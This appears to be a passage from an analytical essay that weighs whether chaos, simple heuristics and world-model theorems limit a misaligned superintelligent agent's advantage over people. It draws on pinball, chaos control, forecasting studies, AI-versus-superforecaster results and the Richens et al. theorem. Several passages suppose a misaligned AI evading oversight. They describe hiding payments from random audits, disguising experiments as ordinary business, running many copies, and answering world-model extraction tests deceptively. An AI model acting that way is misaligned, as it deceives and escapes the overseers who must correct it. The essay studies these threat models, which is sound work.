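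Pinball is the usual example. Nobody can predict a ball's path between the disks beyond about twelve bounces, but skilled players keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with noughts and crosses, which almost everyone can learn to play perfectly, and chess, at which computers have outplayed the best humans since 1997. In pinball, a machine could not beat people by predicting a long series of bounces, so it would have to react faster or be better at avoiding the chaos. Critics add that a machine aiming only for a high score could ignore the rules and drag the ball about with a magnet, or open the cabinet and change the display.

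We therefore cannot infer from the pinball calculation how high a player can score. But avoiding the unpredictable part requires a plan that can do so and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For example, a ship's captain can wait in harbour until a storm has passed, but a cargo of fruit could spoil in the meantime.

### Predicting as far as the next correction

An agent that cannot avoid the unpredictable part may still be able to correct its course. Suppose a player could nudge the pinball at every bounce, and each bounce multiplies the error by exactly five. If the player can measure and correct the ball's path to within a millimetre, the error grows to five millimetres before the next nudge cuts it back to one. The error never reaches the disk's radius of two centimetres, however long the game lasts. Without nudges, the same player loses track of the ball at the second bounce. With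 a precision of a micrometre, one nudge every six bounces is enough.

More generally, an agent can keep its errors tolerable indefinitely if it corrects them at intervals shorter than the time *t* in the earlier formula for chaotic systems. It only has to predict as far as its next correction, so it could steer a system for years with forecasts that are good for a few minutes. But it has to observe the system that often and push it hard enough to correct the errors. A real pinball player can't do either while the ball is among the disks.

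The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on constant observation. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) says that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". Brooks's robot Allen had no map. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved in the direction of the combined force. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry off. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry wandered about and chased moving objects without hitting them. Each had four sensors that detected only whether something was near, and a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

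A robot's sensors show it the present state of the world, which is enough for avoiding a chair. They cannot show what a merger will do to a company in five years, and by the time the results are visible, the company cannot undo the merger. Brooks did not think these robots or the traditional ones were close to human-level intelligence.

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment and pays a cost for each adjustment. Millner and Heyen found that short-run forecasts can partly substitute for long-run ones, and can be more important even when adjustment is costly. An American Economic Association article about the study contrasts this decision-maker with a farmer choosing a crop, who cannot switch crops two months later if the rain fails and so needs a reliable seasonal forecast before planting. An agent can do without long forecasts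 to the extent that it can keep adjusting its decisions as conditions change.

### Making a chaotic system predictable

Sometimes an agent can remove the chaos altogether. Branwen quotes a remark, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on the weather that von Neumann gave around 1950, and may be Dyson's own.

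A double pendulum shows how this can work. It consists of one rod hanging from a pivot and another hanging from the end of the first, and its motion is chaotic when it swings hard. Acheson's *A pendulum theorem* (1993) showed how small, fast up-and-down vibrations of the pivot can keep a chain of such rods balanced upright, one on top of another. Acheson and Tom Mullin then did this with real double and triple pendulums. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Kapitza’s Pendulum* (2016), Acheson recalls that the pendulums would gradually wobble back to the vertical after being pushed over by as much as 40 degrees.

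The mathematics is simplest for a single light rod of length *l* with a weight at the end. The upright position becomes stable when

(aω)² > 2gl,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, *ω* is the angular frequency of the vibration, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre each way needs about 32 vibrations a second. Averaged over each vibration, the shaking then pushes a leaning rod back towards the vertical more strongly than gravity pulls it over.

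The motor shakes the pivot without measuring or predicting anything. The person who sets it up has to know some physics, because shaking too hard makes the upright position unstable again. But nobody has to work out how the pendulum would have swung if left alone.

Physicists can also control chaos with much smaller pushes. A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating patterns of motion, which it soon leaves because they are unstable. The experimenter waits until the system comes near one of these patterns, then nudges it once per cycle to keep it there. The method requires some observations of the system but no detailed model. Experimenters have used this and similar techniques to control chaos in chemical reactions and heart tissue.

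In all these cases the experimenter has the system in a laboratory and is free to push it. Weather control, von Neumann's own example, has been less successful. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but that they would have to adjust their actions every day as the uncertainties grew. More than seventy years after von Neumann's lecture, nobody can steer a hurricane. An agent that wanted to control an economy would need something like the pendulum's pivot, a place where a modest push affects the whole system. A central bank's interest rate might be one, but the agent would first have to gain control of it.

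### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

Critics object that the argument from chaos would also apply to human planners, who have put astronauts on the Moon and run companies for centuries despite unpredictable weather, markets and neighbours. Either people's models of the world are accurate enough for long plans, or such plans do not require accurate models.

This defeats any strong version that rests on chaos alone. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this problem by applying premise 2 only to machines, which they think can cope only with what someone has modelled. Brooks's robots are some evidence against that restriction, because they did not model the people walking around a room but still coped with them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that avoiding collisions is a simple task, and that Brooks chose the rules to suit it. But their claim would then be about which tasks are too hard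 for machines, rather than what machines can do in general, and tests of AI agents can show whether it is right.

The objection is much less effective against the weak version. Replacing "AI" with "human" in that version produces the claim that no person has a decisive edge over other people with equally good tools. That claim may well be roughly true.

Still, chaos alone is not enough to support the weak version, which also assumes that people with AI tools can find most of the useful regularities in the world, leaving little for a more intelligent agent to discover. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to the same chaotic atmosphere and wrongly concluded that weather forecasting had little room to improve. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay also argued that the essay has to rule out every long-term strategy that could give an AI a significant advantage, whereas the AI has to find only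 one that works.

### How much of an advantage remains

AI Impacts agrees with Barak and Edelman that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits in a chaotic system, but rejects their conclusion. Even where nobody can beat a simple heuristic, it argues, finding the heuristic and learning to use it is difficult. Statistical evidence on when simple rules predict well does not bear on this difficulty, because people cannot use even an excellent rule until they have thought of it.

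AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that it is close to zero. AI Impacts' conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it presents its page as a starting point for discussion.

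A small gap could still matter. Suppose chance alone decides nine contests out of ten, and the more skilled side always wins the tenth. That side wins 55 percent of contests overall, and in a series of 101 independent contests, it wins the majority about 84 percent of the time.

A possible answer from Barak and Edelman is that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took many scientists, but undergraduates now learn it. If an AI adviser discovers a good heuristic, the people it advises can use it too. This works best for heuristics that people can test quickly. A rule for running a company over a decade might take a decade to test, and until then the board would have to trust the adviser.

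On persuasion, AI Impacts is closer to Barak and Edelman. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This would limit a superintelligence that tried thousands of arguments on a simulated brain to find one that worked, as some people fear. It would have to fall back on heuristics about how people behave, and people already have good ones, because they can use their own similar brains to imagine being in someone else's place. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low, but it had not checked this against the record of human brainwashing. However, a persuader does not always need a copy. A company can test ten versions of an advertisement on real readers and keep the one that sells most.

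### What feedback costs

That kind of testing takes time and money. Barak and Edelman point out that every interaction with the real world has a cost, and a company cannot take back a move as a chess program can. Thinking faster does not make the results arrive sooner. An agent that finds out once a year whether its strategy is working gets ten chances to correct it in a decade, even if it thinks a million times faster than a human.

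An AI can get around some of this by copying itself. A thousand copies, each trying a variation in a different town, could collect as many results in a month as one copy would in 83 years. But they would also need a thousand times the resources, and people would have a thousand chances to notice them.

The system may also respond to attempts to control it. A pendulum doesn't adapt to being shaken, but some pinball machines release extra balls once a player has used the same ramp a few times, perhaps because the designers wanted to make the game chaotic again. An auditor at the shipping company can pick invoices at random, and the AI can't predict which ones, however intelligent it is. It could make every invoice look right, so that the auditor's choice wouldn't matter, but this is more work than hiding a few payments. If the auditor and the banks react within hours, while the AI takes weeks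 to see the effect of each move, they may be able to reverse its moves before it can build on them.

People defending against a misaligned agent also have to pay for feedback and wait for it, so the expense and delay do not determine who would win. Both are probably a greater burden for the agent, because it has to keep its purpose secret. A company trying a new strategy can ask customers what they think and hire experts to study the results. The agent would have to disguise its experiments as ordinary business and give up any it could not disguise.

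## When simple rules predict as well as complex models

An agent that has to disguise its experiments can run only a few, so it has little data to learn from. This limits the agent less than it might seem, because a crude rule often predicts better than a detailed model when data are scarce. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics can save effort without losing accuracy, contrary to the common view. They report cases in which extra information makes predictions worse, even when collecting it takes no effort.

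Such cases count against premise 2, but they may support the weak version of the argument from complexity, because a more intelligent agent gains little where the best available rule is one anybody can follow.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same model many times, each time to a new sample of data, bias is the distance between the model's average prediction and the truth, and variance is how widely its predictions scatter around that average. Noise is error due to chance, which no model can remove.

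A flexible model can take many shapes, which gives it low bias but also lets it fit accidents in the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves, which can have more bends the higher their degree, to random samples of 30 days. Each increase in degree improved the fit to the sample, but a curve of degree 4 predicted other days best. Curves with more bends did worse because they followed chance warm spells in the sample. They then invented a place where the true pattern had degree 3. A curve of degree 10 can match that pattern exactly and a curve of degree 2 can't, but with 30 noisy observations, the curve of degree 2 predicted better.

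A café example shows how much data a flexible model needs. Suppose the owner wants to predict the number of customers each day, which varies by chance by about ten either way. If we count customers in tens, this noise has a variance of 1. The owner's rule of thumb is to expect 80 customers on weekdays and 120 at weekends. Because the rule ignores the weather and school holidays, it misses the true average by three customers, a bias of 0.3. The rule doesn't depend on past data, so it adds no variance, and its mean squared error is 0.3² + 1 = 1.09.

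A consultant offers a regression model with 20 parameters, such as the effects of rain and of holidays, and no bias. Estimating 20 parameters from *n* past days adds a variance of about 20/*n*. The rule of thumb therefore predicts better as long as

20/n > 0.09, or n < 222.

With 100 days of records, the model's error is 1.20, worse than the rule's 1.09. With 1,000 days it falls to 1.02, but even unlimited data would lower it only to 1.00, about 8 percent below the rule's error. If the number of customers varied randomly by twenty instead of ten, the model would need 889 days of records to match the rule, because noisier data make every parameter harder to estimate.

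The records also have to come from a situation that still exists. If a rival café opens across the road, the effect of rain on the number of customers may change, and the owner would then have to start collecting data again. Simple rules therefore have an advantage when conditions change, even if people have kept records for a long time.

### Deciding on one clue

Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things is larger. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more people. They check clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, which might be whether a city has a football team in the top league. A clue's reliability is the share of pairs it gets right, counting only pairs where it favours one city. As soon as a clue favours one city, they choose that city and ignore the rest of the clues.

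Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 problems, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones, even though it used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. Simply counting the clues in favour of each side also beat regression. Before hearing the results, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

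Regression is not a very strong benchmark, so Chater and colleagues tried the city problem with a neural network and other more flexible methods. Take-the-best did as well or better when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, and worse when they learned from more. But Chater and colleagues scored the methods partly on cities used for training, which rewards memorization. Brighton repeated the comparison, scoring the methods only on new cities, and take-the-best predicted more accurately than the others at every sample size.

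Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by the overlap between clues. A city with a top football team is also more likely to have a university, so the second clue adds less than it seems to. The flexible methods estimate this overlap badly from a few dozen cities. When Gigerenzer and Brighton altered take-the-best to allow for the overlap, it became no better than its rivals. But in an artificial environment with unrelated clues, the altered version performed better, even though the original had no bias there. Whether a rule will work depends on the environment and the amount of data as well as the rule itself.

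### Splitting the money equally

Another well-studied heuristic is to divide money equally, as the shipping company's AI would if it put a tenth of its money into each of ten banks. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, given their average returns, their risks and how closely they move together. But according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he split his own retirement savings equally.

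DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the methods was consistently better. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, explains why with two investments that are really identical. Each has an expected return of 8 percent and the same risk, and their returns have a correlation ρ of 0.99. The best division is half and half. For two equally risky investments with expected returns μ₁ and μ₂, Markowitz's method puts into the first a share of

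(μ₁ − ρμ₂) / ((1 − ρ)(μ₁ + μ₂)).

If an investor estimates the first return as 9 percent, one percentage point too high, this share jumps from 50 to 635 percent. To follow the method, the investor would have to borrow and sell an amount of the second investment worth more than five times their wealth, which is absurd. The equal split avoids this problem because it uses no estimates.

Investors usually estimate returns from five or ten years of data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of data to beat the equal split with 25 investments, and about 500 years with 50, which is longer than most companies last.

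DeMiguel and colleagues present the equal split only as a standard that other methods should have to beat, not as the best possible rule. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no method consistently beat the equal split, but more methods beat it on particular datasets. On one dataset, Markowitz's method earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as the equal split, and on another less than a third as much. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) found that investors can sometimes beat the equal split by combining it with estimated portfolios or with machine learning.

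Skill is also unusually hard to show in finance, because thousands of well-paid people with fast computers look for mistakes in share prices, and their trading removes most of those they find. A misaligned agent might find much easier gains in a field where nobody has been looking for them.

### Last week's flu

In 2008, Google engineers began to estimate the spread of flu in the United States from Google searches. They started with 50 million search terms and chose 45 whose frequency matched the share of doctor visits that were for flu. Their system, Google Flu Trends, was built on data from years when flu came in winter, and it missed the swine flu outbreak that began in spring 2009. The engineers then increased the number of terms to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed the service in 2015.

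*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses only one number. The rule predicts that flu will account for the same share of doctor visits this week as it did last week. Between March 2007 and August 2015, that share averaged 1.8 percent. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the rule's predictions by 0.20.

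The comparison slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. Health officials revise their weekly figures after publishing them, and the main test used the final versions, which a forecaster would not yet have had. In the weeks with first-release figures available, the average error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A simple regression based on the same single number had a slightly lower error than the rule, 0.24.

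The economist Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that the rule succeeds because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose the share of flu visits jumps from 2 to 5 percent and stays there. A model built around the old average will be about three percentage points too low every week until someone changes it, but the rule is wrong for only one week. The rule works by feedback, which also has disadvantages. Any chance error in last week's figure carries over into this week's forecast, and in an epidemic that doubles every week, the forecast is always half the true figure.

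Castle adds that complex models can also be adaptive. *Influenza forecasting with Google Flu Trends* reports that adding Google search data to a model of recent flu cases improved the model's forecasts. The failure of Google Flu Trends is therefore stronger evidence against relying on old patterns without correction than against complexity.

### Catching a ball

Some heuristics guide movement instead of producing a forecast. A baseball fielder who sees a ball high in the air does not have to work out where it will land. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the gaze heuristic, in which the fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. If the ball is at height *h* above the fielder's eyes and the angle of gaze is θ, the horizontal distance to the ball is

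d = h / tan θ.

With θ constant, the distance shrinks in proportion to the height, so the fielder and the ball arrive at the same place together. The fielder can ignore the wind and the ball's spin and speed. While the ball is still rising, they must instead run so that its image rises at a constant rate. Dogs also hold an angle constant to catch frisbees, as dragonflies do to catch prey.

The gaze heuristic works only if the fielder can see the ball all the time, respond at once, and run fast enough. It doesn't help the fielder choose where to stand before the batter hits the ball.

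### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer sums up these findings in the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from his 2022 book published in Behavioral Scientist, he responds to the objection that algorithms have become much bigger and better since Google Flu Trends. He argues that the principle applies to every algorithm that uses the past to predict an uncertain future. On this view, AI's successes in chess, Go and face recognition give little reason to expect similar success in business or politics.

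Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a pattern in economic forecasting that fits the principle. Economists did better than simple rules at predicting government spending, which changes slowly, and worse at predicting interest rates, which are volatile. They did about as well as the rules at predicting growth in national output.

However, whether a situation is stable can depend on which of its features a model uses. Swine flu broke the seasonal pattern on which Google relied, but it still spread from person to person. Models of infection use that fact and do not depend on flu arriving in winter, although they require numbers that are hard to obtain, such as how many people have the disease. Still, an agent faces a more stable situation if it can find a regularity that lasts while other features change, and intelligence might help it do so.

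The explanation based on variance also needs updating for modern AI. Ben Taieb and Taylor point out in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that some very large neural networks fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict new cases well. As developers add parameters, the prediction error first falls, then rises, as the café example would suggest, and then falls again once the network has more than enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to estimate a large network's variance.

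### Chosen afterwards, against weak opponents

Critics of this research suspect that researchers choose a rule after they know it has worked. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that a rule for American presidential elections, fixed by the historian Allan Lichtman in 1984, had predicted every winner since, including Donald Trump in 2016. Lichtman did not change the rule to fit the results, but a coin has a one in 512 chance of being right about nine elections in a row. If several hundred people had published a rule in 1984, one of them might well have a perfect record by luck. In 2024 Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win.

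Other rules pass this test more easily. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they treated customers as lost after nine months without a purchase. The researchers compared that rule with a standard statistical model. The rule misclassified 23 percent of the airline's customers, and the model misclassified 27 percent. For the clothing company, the rule misclassified 17 percent and the model 25 percent. The two were equally accurate for an online CD shop.

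A related complaint is that the simple rules are compared with weak alternatives. Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the flu study covers only one data series and very few rival methods. Google Flu Trends was also already a well-known failure when the rule was tested against it. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that simple models do better in some situations and complex models in others, and say that researchers should work out when each does better.

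### Forecasting competitions and the weather

Open competitions are a fairer test, because anyone can enter and entrants must submit forecasts before they see the outcomes. The best known are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The M4 competition in 2018 used 100,000 series of economic, demographic and other data. The winner combined a neural network with a traditional smoothing method, and Castle cites it as proof that a highly complex model can come first. But none of the entries that relied on machine learning alone beat an average of three simple methods.

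In the M5 competition in 2020, teams forecast sales of thousands of products at Walmart stores. Most of the top entries used machine learning, and the winner was more than 20 percent more accurate than the best simple benchmark, but over 90 percent of the teams failed to beat that benchmark. In the M6 competition, which began in 2022, teams predicted how 100 shares and funds would rank against one another. Most did worse than a benchmark that gave every investment the same chance of every rank.

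Many of the winning entries in M4 and M5 trained one model on a large number of series at once. Ben Taieb and Taylor explain that a model trained this way can be more complex with less risk of fitting chance patterns. If the café belonged to a chain of 100, each with 100 days of records, and rain and holidays had the same effects everywhere, the consultant would have 10,000 days to learn from. The estimation error would fall from 0.20 to 0.002. An AI system trained on records from thousands of companies could likewise start work at a new company without learning everything from that company's short history.

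Weather forecasting is the clearest success for complex learned models. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather, beat the leading European physics simulation on roughly 90 percent of the measures compared, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Its developers did not program in the equations of the atmosphere. The weather is chaotic, but the physical laws behind it do not change, and meteorologists have an enormous number of records. An argument about complexity needs to distinguish chaos, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, from a change in the underlying pattern, which makes old data misleading.

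Learned weather models have trouble with events unlike any in their training data. When Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, the model could no longer forecast cyclones of that strength accurately. It did much better when the training data included such storms from a different ocean. This supports Gigerenzer's warning about relying on the past, but a model trained on data from many places may face fewer events unlike any in that data.

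### AI systems against expert forecasters

Wars, elections and policy decisions are harder for AI to predict than the weather, and closer to what a misaligned agent would need to predict. Results on such events also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that trained people will keep pace with AI. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), Lu tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models scored better than the crowd of ordinary forecasters, but clearly worse than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

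That gap has since nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions drawn from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final answer.

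The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises another objection in *Not So Fast*, arguing that AI systems rely on market prices and will therefore repeat the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates, but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

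Copying the market price is a simple heuristic that works very well. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, calculates that a forecaster who always copied the price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. Superforecasters beat the copier by 4.67 points, and Cassi's system beat it by 5.67. The rule is simple to use, but it relies on a price that already combines the judgment of everyone who has placed a bet.

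Metaculus runs live contests between its professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots, so the comparison does not depend on old predictions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
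|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026, but they took only six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

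Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI system has clearly outperformed the best people. But the results fit two explanations. The bots may be approaching the limit set by irreducible error, in which case their scores will level off a little above the professionals'. Or they may be passing the human level and will keep improving, as chess programs did in the 1990s. The next few seasons should help show which is right.

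The results fit the stable-world principle less well. World events are unstable and poorly defined, yet the largest and most complex algorithms built so far predict them about as well as the best people can. One possible reason is that a language model, though complex, can also use simple rules. Like a superforecaster, it can start from how often similar events have happened, or from the last known figure, and adjust a little for the news.

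### Who chooses the rule

Knowing when to split money equally takes some intelligence, even though doing it takes none. People are only fairly good at judging when a simple rule will work. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule for comparing two things when a person has heard of only one of them: assume that the familiar one is larger. The rule is right 86 percent of the time for the populations of Swiss cities, but only 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, for their distances from the town of Interlaken. In an experiment, 89 percent of participants relied on the rule for population, and 54 percent still relied on it for distance.

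Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that an agent must have a detailed model of whatever it steers. A fielder, an investor and a flu forecaster can all do well without one. But somebody has to know enough about the situation to pick a suitable rule. A misaligned agent could take its rules from people, who have found many good ones, or find new ones by testing candidates on past data.

A more intelligent agent gains very little if its opponents already follow the best rule, as investors who split their money equally may do. It could gain a lot if they follow a rule that does no better than chance, as the participants who judged distances by familiarity did. The studies of heuristics cannot show which case is more common, because researchers chose the problems and usually supplied the rules.

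Rules also stop working, and it can take a long time to find out. Suppose the café owner's rule was right on average until a new rival began taking seven customers a day. The daily number of customers still varies by about ten by chance, so the average error over *n* days is uncertain by about 10/√*n* customers. The owner needs eight or nine days before the loss is twice this uncertainty and begins to be distinguishable from bad luck. A company with the same problem in a decision it makes once a year would need eight or nine years.

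An agent that watched a thousand companies at once could notice the change much sooner, and so could people using an AI tool to do the same. They would also have to act on the warning. Google's engineers could compare their flu estimates with the official figures every week, and they kept revising the system for years before Google shut it down.

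## How much of its environment an agent must model

A rule that predicts this week's flu from last week's doesn't help decide where to build a hospital. An agent with many goals would need many such rules, so it might do better to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. Several researchers have tried to prove a stronger claim, that no agent can succeed at a wide enough range of goals without this knowledge. If they are right, premise 2 holds for general agents, though perhaps not for an agent that does only one thing.

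### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If that were so, premise 2 would be true of anything that controls a system.

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the theorem proves much less. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as orderly as possible must respond to a given situation in the same way every time. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pairing of situations with responses as a model, but the pairing may assign the same response to every situation. A brick that holds a door open, for example, does the same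 thing in every wind, so nobody could learn anything about the wind by studying the brick.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that if one answer is almost always correct on a test of knowledge, an agent can score well by always giving it. A night watchman who writes "no fire" in the log every evening will almost always be right, even if he never checks. A theorem about world models therefore has to concern tasks that an agent can't pass by always giving the same answer.

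### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues study an agent in a finite, unchanging environment. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can always get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals join simple ones in sequence, or let the agent choose between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Each order is a sequence of three sub-goals, so the goal has a depth of 3.

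The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 reaches it at least 54 percent of the time. The theorem applies to agents whose failure rate stays below some limit for every goal up to a certain depth. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the probability of every outcome of every action, to within a known margin.

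The proof turns the agent's choices into bets. Suppose a ship that takes a certain canal arrives on time with probability *P*, and we want to learn *P* from the agent that steers the ship. We ask the agent to raise a red or blue flag and then take the canal 50 times. It reaches its goal if it raised the red flag and arrives on time at most *k* times, or if it raised the blue flag and arrives on time more than *k* times. The agent cannot affect the traffic in the canal, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome, and the flag shows us which one it chose.

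We then repeat the question with different values of *k*. If the ship is on time for half its trips, a good agent raises the blue flag when *k* is 0 and the red flag when *k* is 50. It switches when the two alternatives are about equally likely, which happens when *k* is close to 50*P*. If it switches at 25, we estimate *P* as 25/50. Doing the same for every action in every state gives us the whole world model.

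An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative, but only if the two are close. The probabilities of the alternatives add up to 1, so if the agent chooses one with probability *q*, its failure rate requires that

q ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − q), or q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

With a failure rate of 0.1, *q* must be at least 47.4 percent. If *P* is 0.5, the ship has a 44.4 percent chance of arriving on time at most 24 times and a 55.6 percent chance of doing so at most 25 times. The agent therefore has to switch at exactly 25.

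### How accurate the model must be

The ship's goal has a depth of 101, because the agent must raise a flag and then, on each of 50 trips, enter the canal and arrive in the required way. For a goal depth of *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This limit is looser than the exact calculation for the ship because the formula relies on an inequality that must hold for every *P*, *n* and δ. The table shows how the limit changes when *P* stays at 0.5.

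| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its choices still reveal *P* to within 0.075.

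Savage had earlier proved that a person with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if they had definite beliefs about the world. Those beliefs could all be false, since someone can be consistently wrong. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds, so they can recover the environment's actual probabilities.

The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent could learn enough from simple tasks that it could, in principle, carry out tasks nobody trained it for. They suggest this as one explanation for the unplanned abilities of large language models. It also means that harmless training tasks could give a misaligned agent the world model it needs for a harmful task.

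To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement through it, and made the agents more competent by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, even at depths where it usually did well, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. But the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, consistent with the formula. The theorem's strictest assumption can apparently be relaxed, at least in an environment this small.

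### What the theorem does not require

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. A captain who just wants to arrive on time today needs to know only that the canal is more reliable than the open sea. The captain makes the same choice whether 90 percent of canal trips and 60 percent of sea trips arrive on time, or 20 and 10 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, cannot be used to bound any single transition probability.

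An agent also doesn't have to know about rare events. Suppose the canal is blocked on one trip in a thousand. With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of a blockage. An agent that treated a blockage as impossible would pass the test, because 50 trips usually go by without one. The largest possible error falls below one in a thousand only at a goal depth of about 2,200. The theorem therefore allows a misaligned agent to be competent at most things and still be unprepared for rare events, which might include a surprise inspection or a bank failure.

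Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A taxi driver's habits might reveal how often each road is blocked, even if the driver never thinks about it. This matters little for the argument about complexity, since an agent has to get the information from somewhere whether or not it plans with it. This need for information also counts against the hope of avoiding the problem by training agents to react without a model, as Brooks recommended.

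The theorem might also help people control an agent. Developers could extract the agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the extraction works only if the agent sincerely pursues the goals people give it. A misaligned agent that recognized the test could make whichever choice suited its own purposes.

### Which domains an agent can learn

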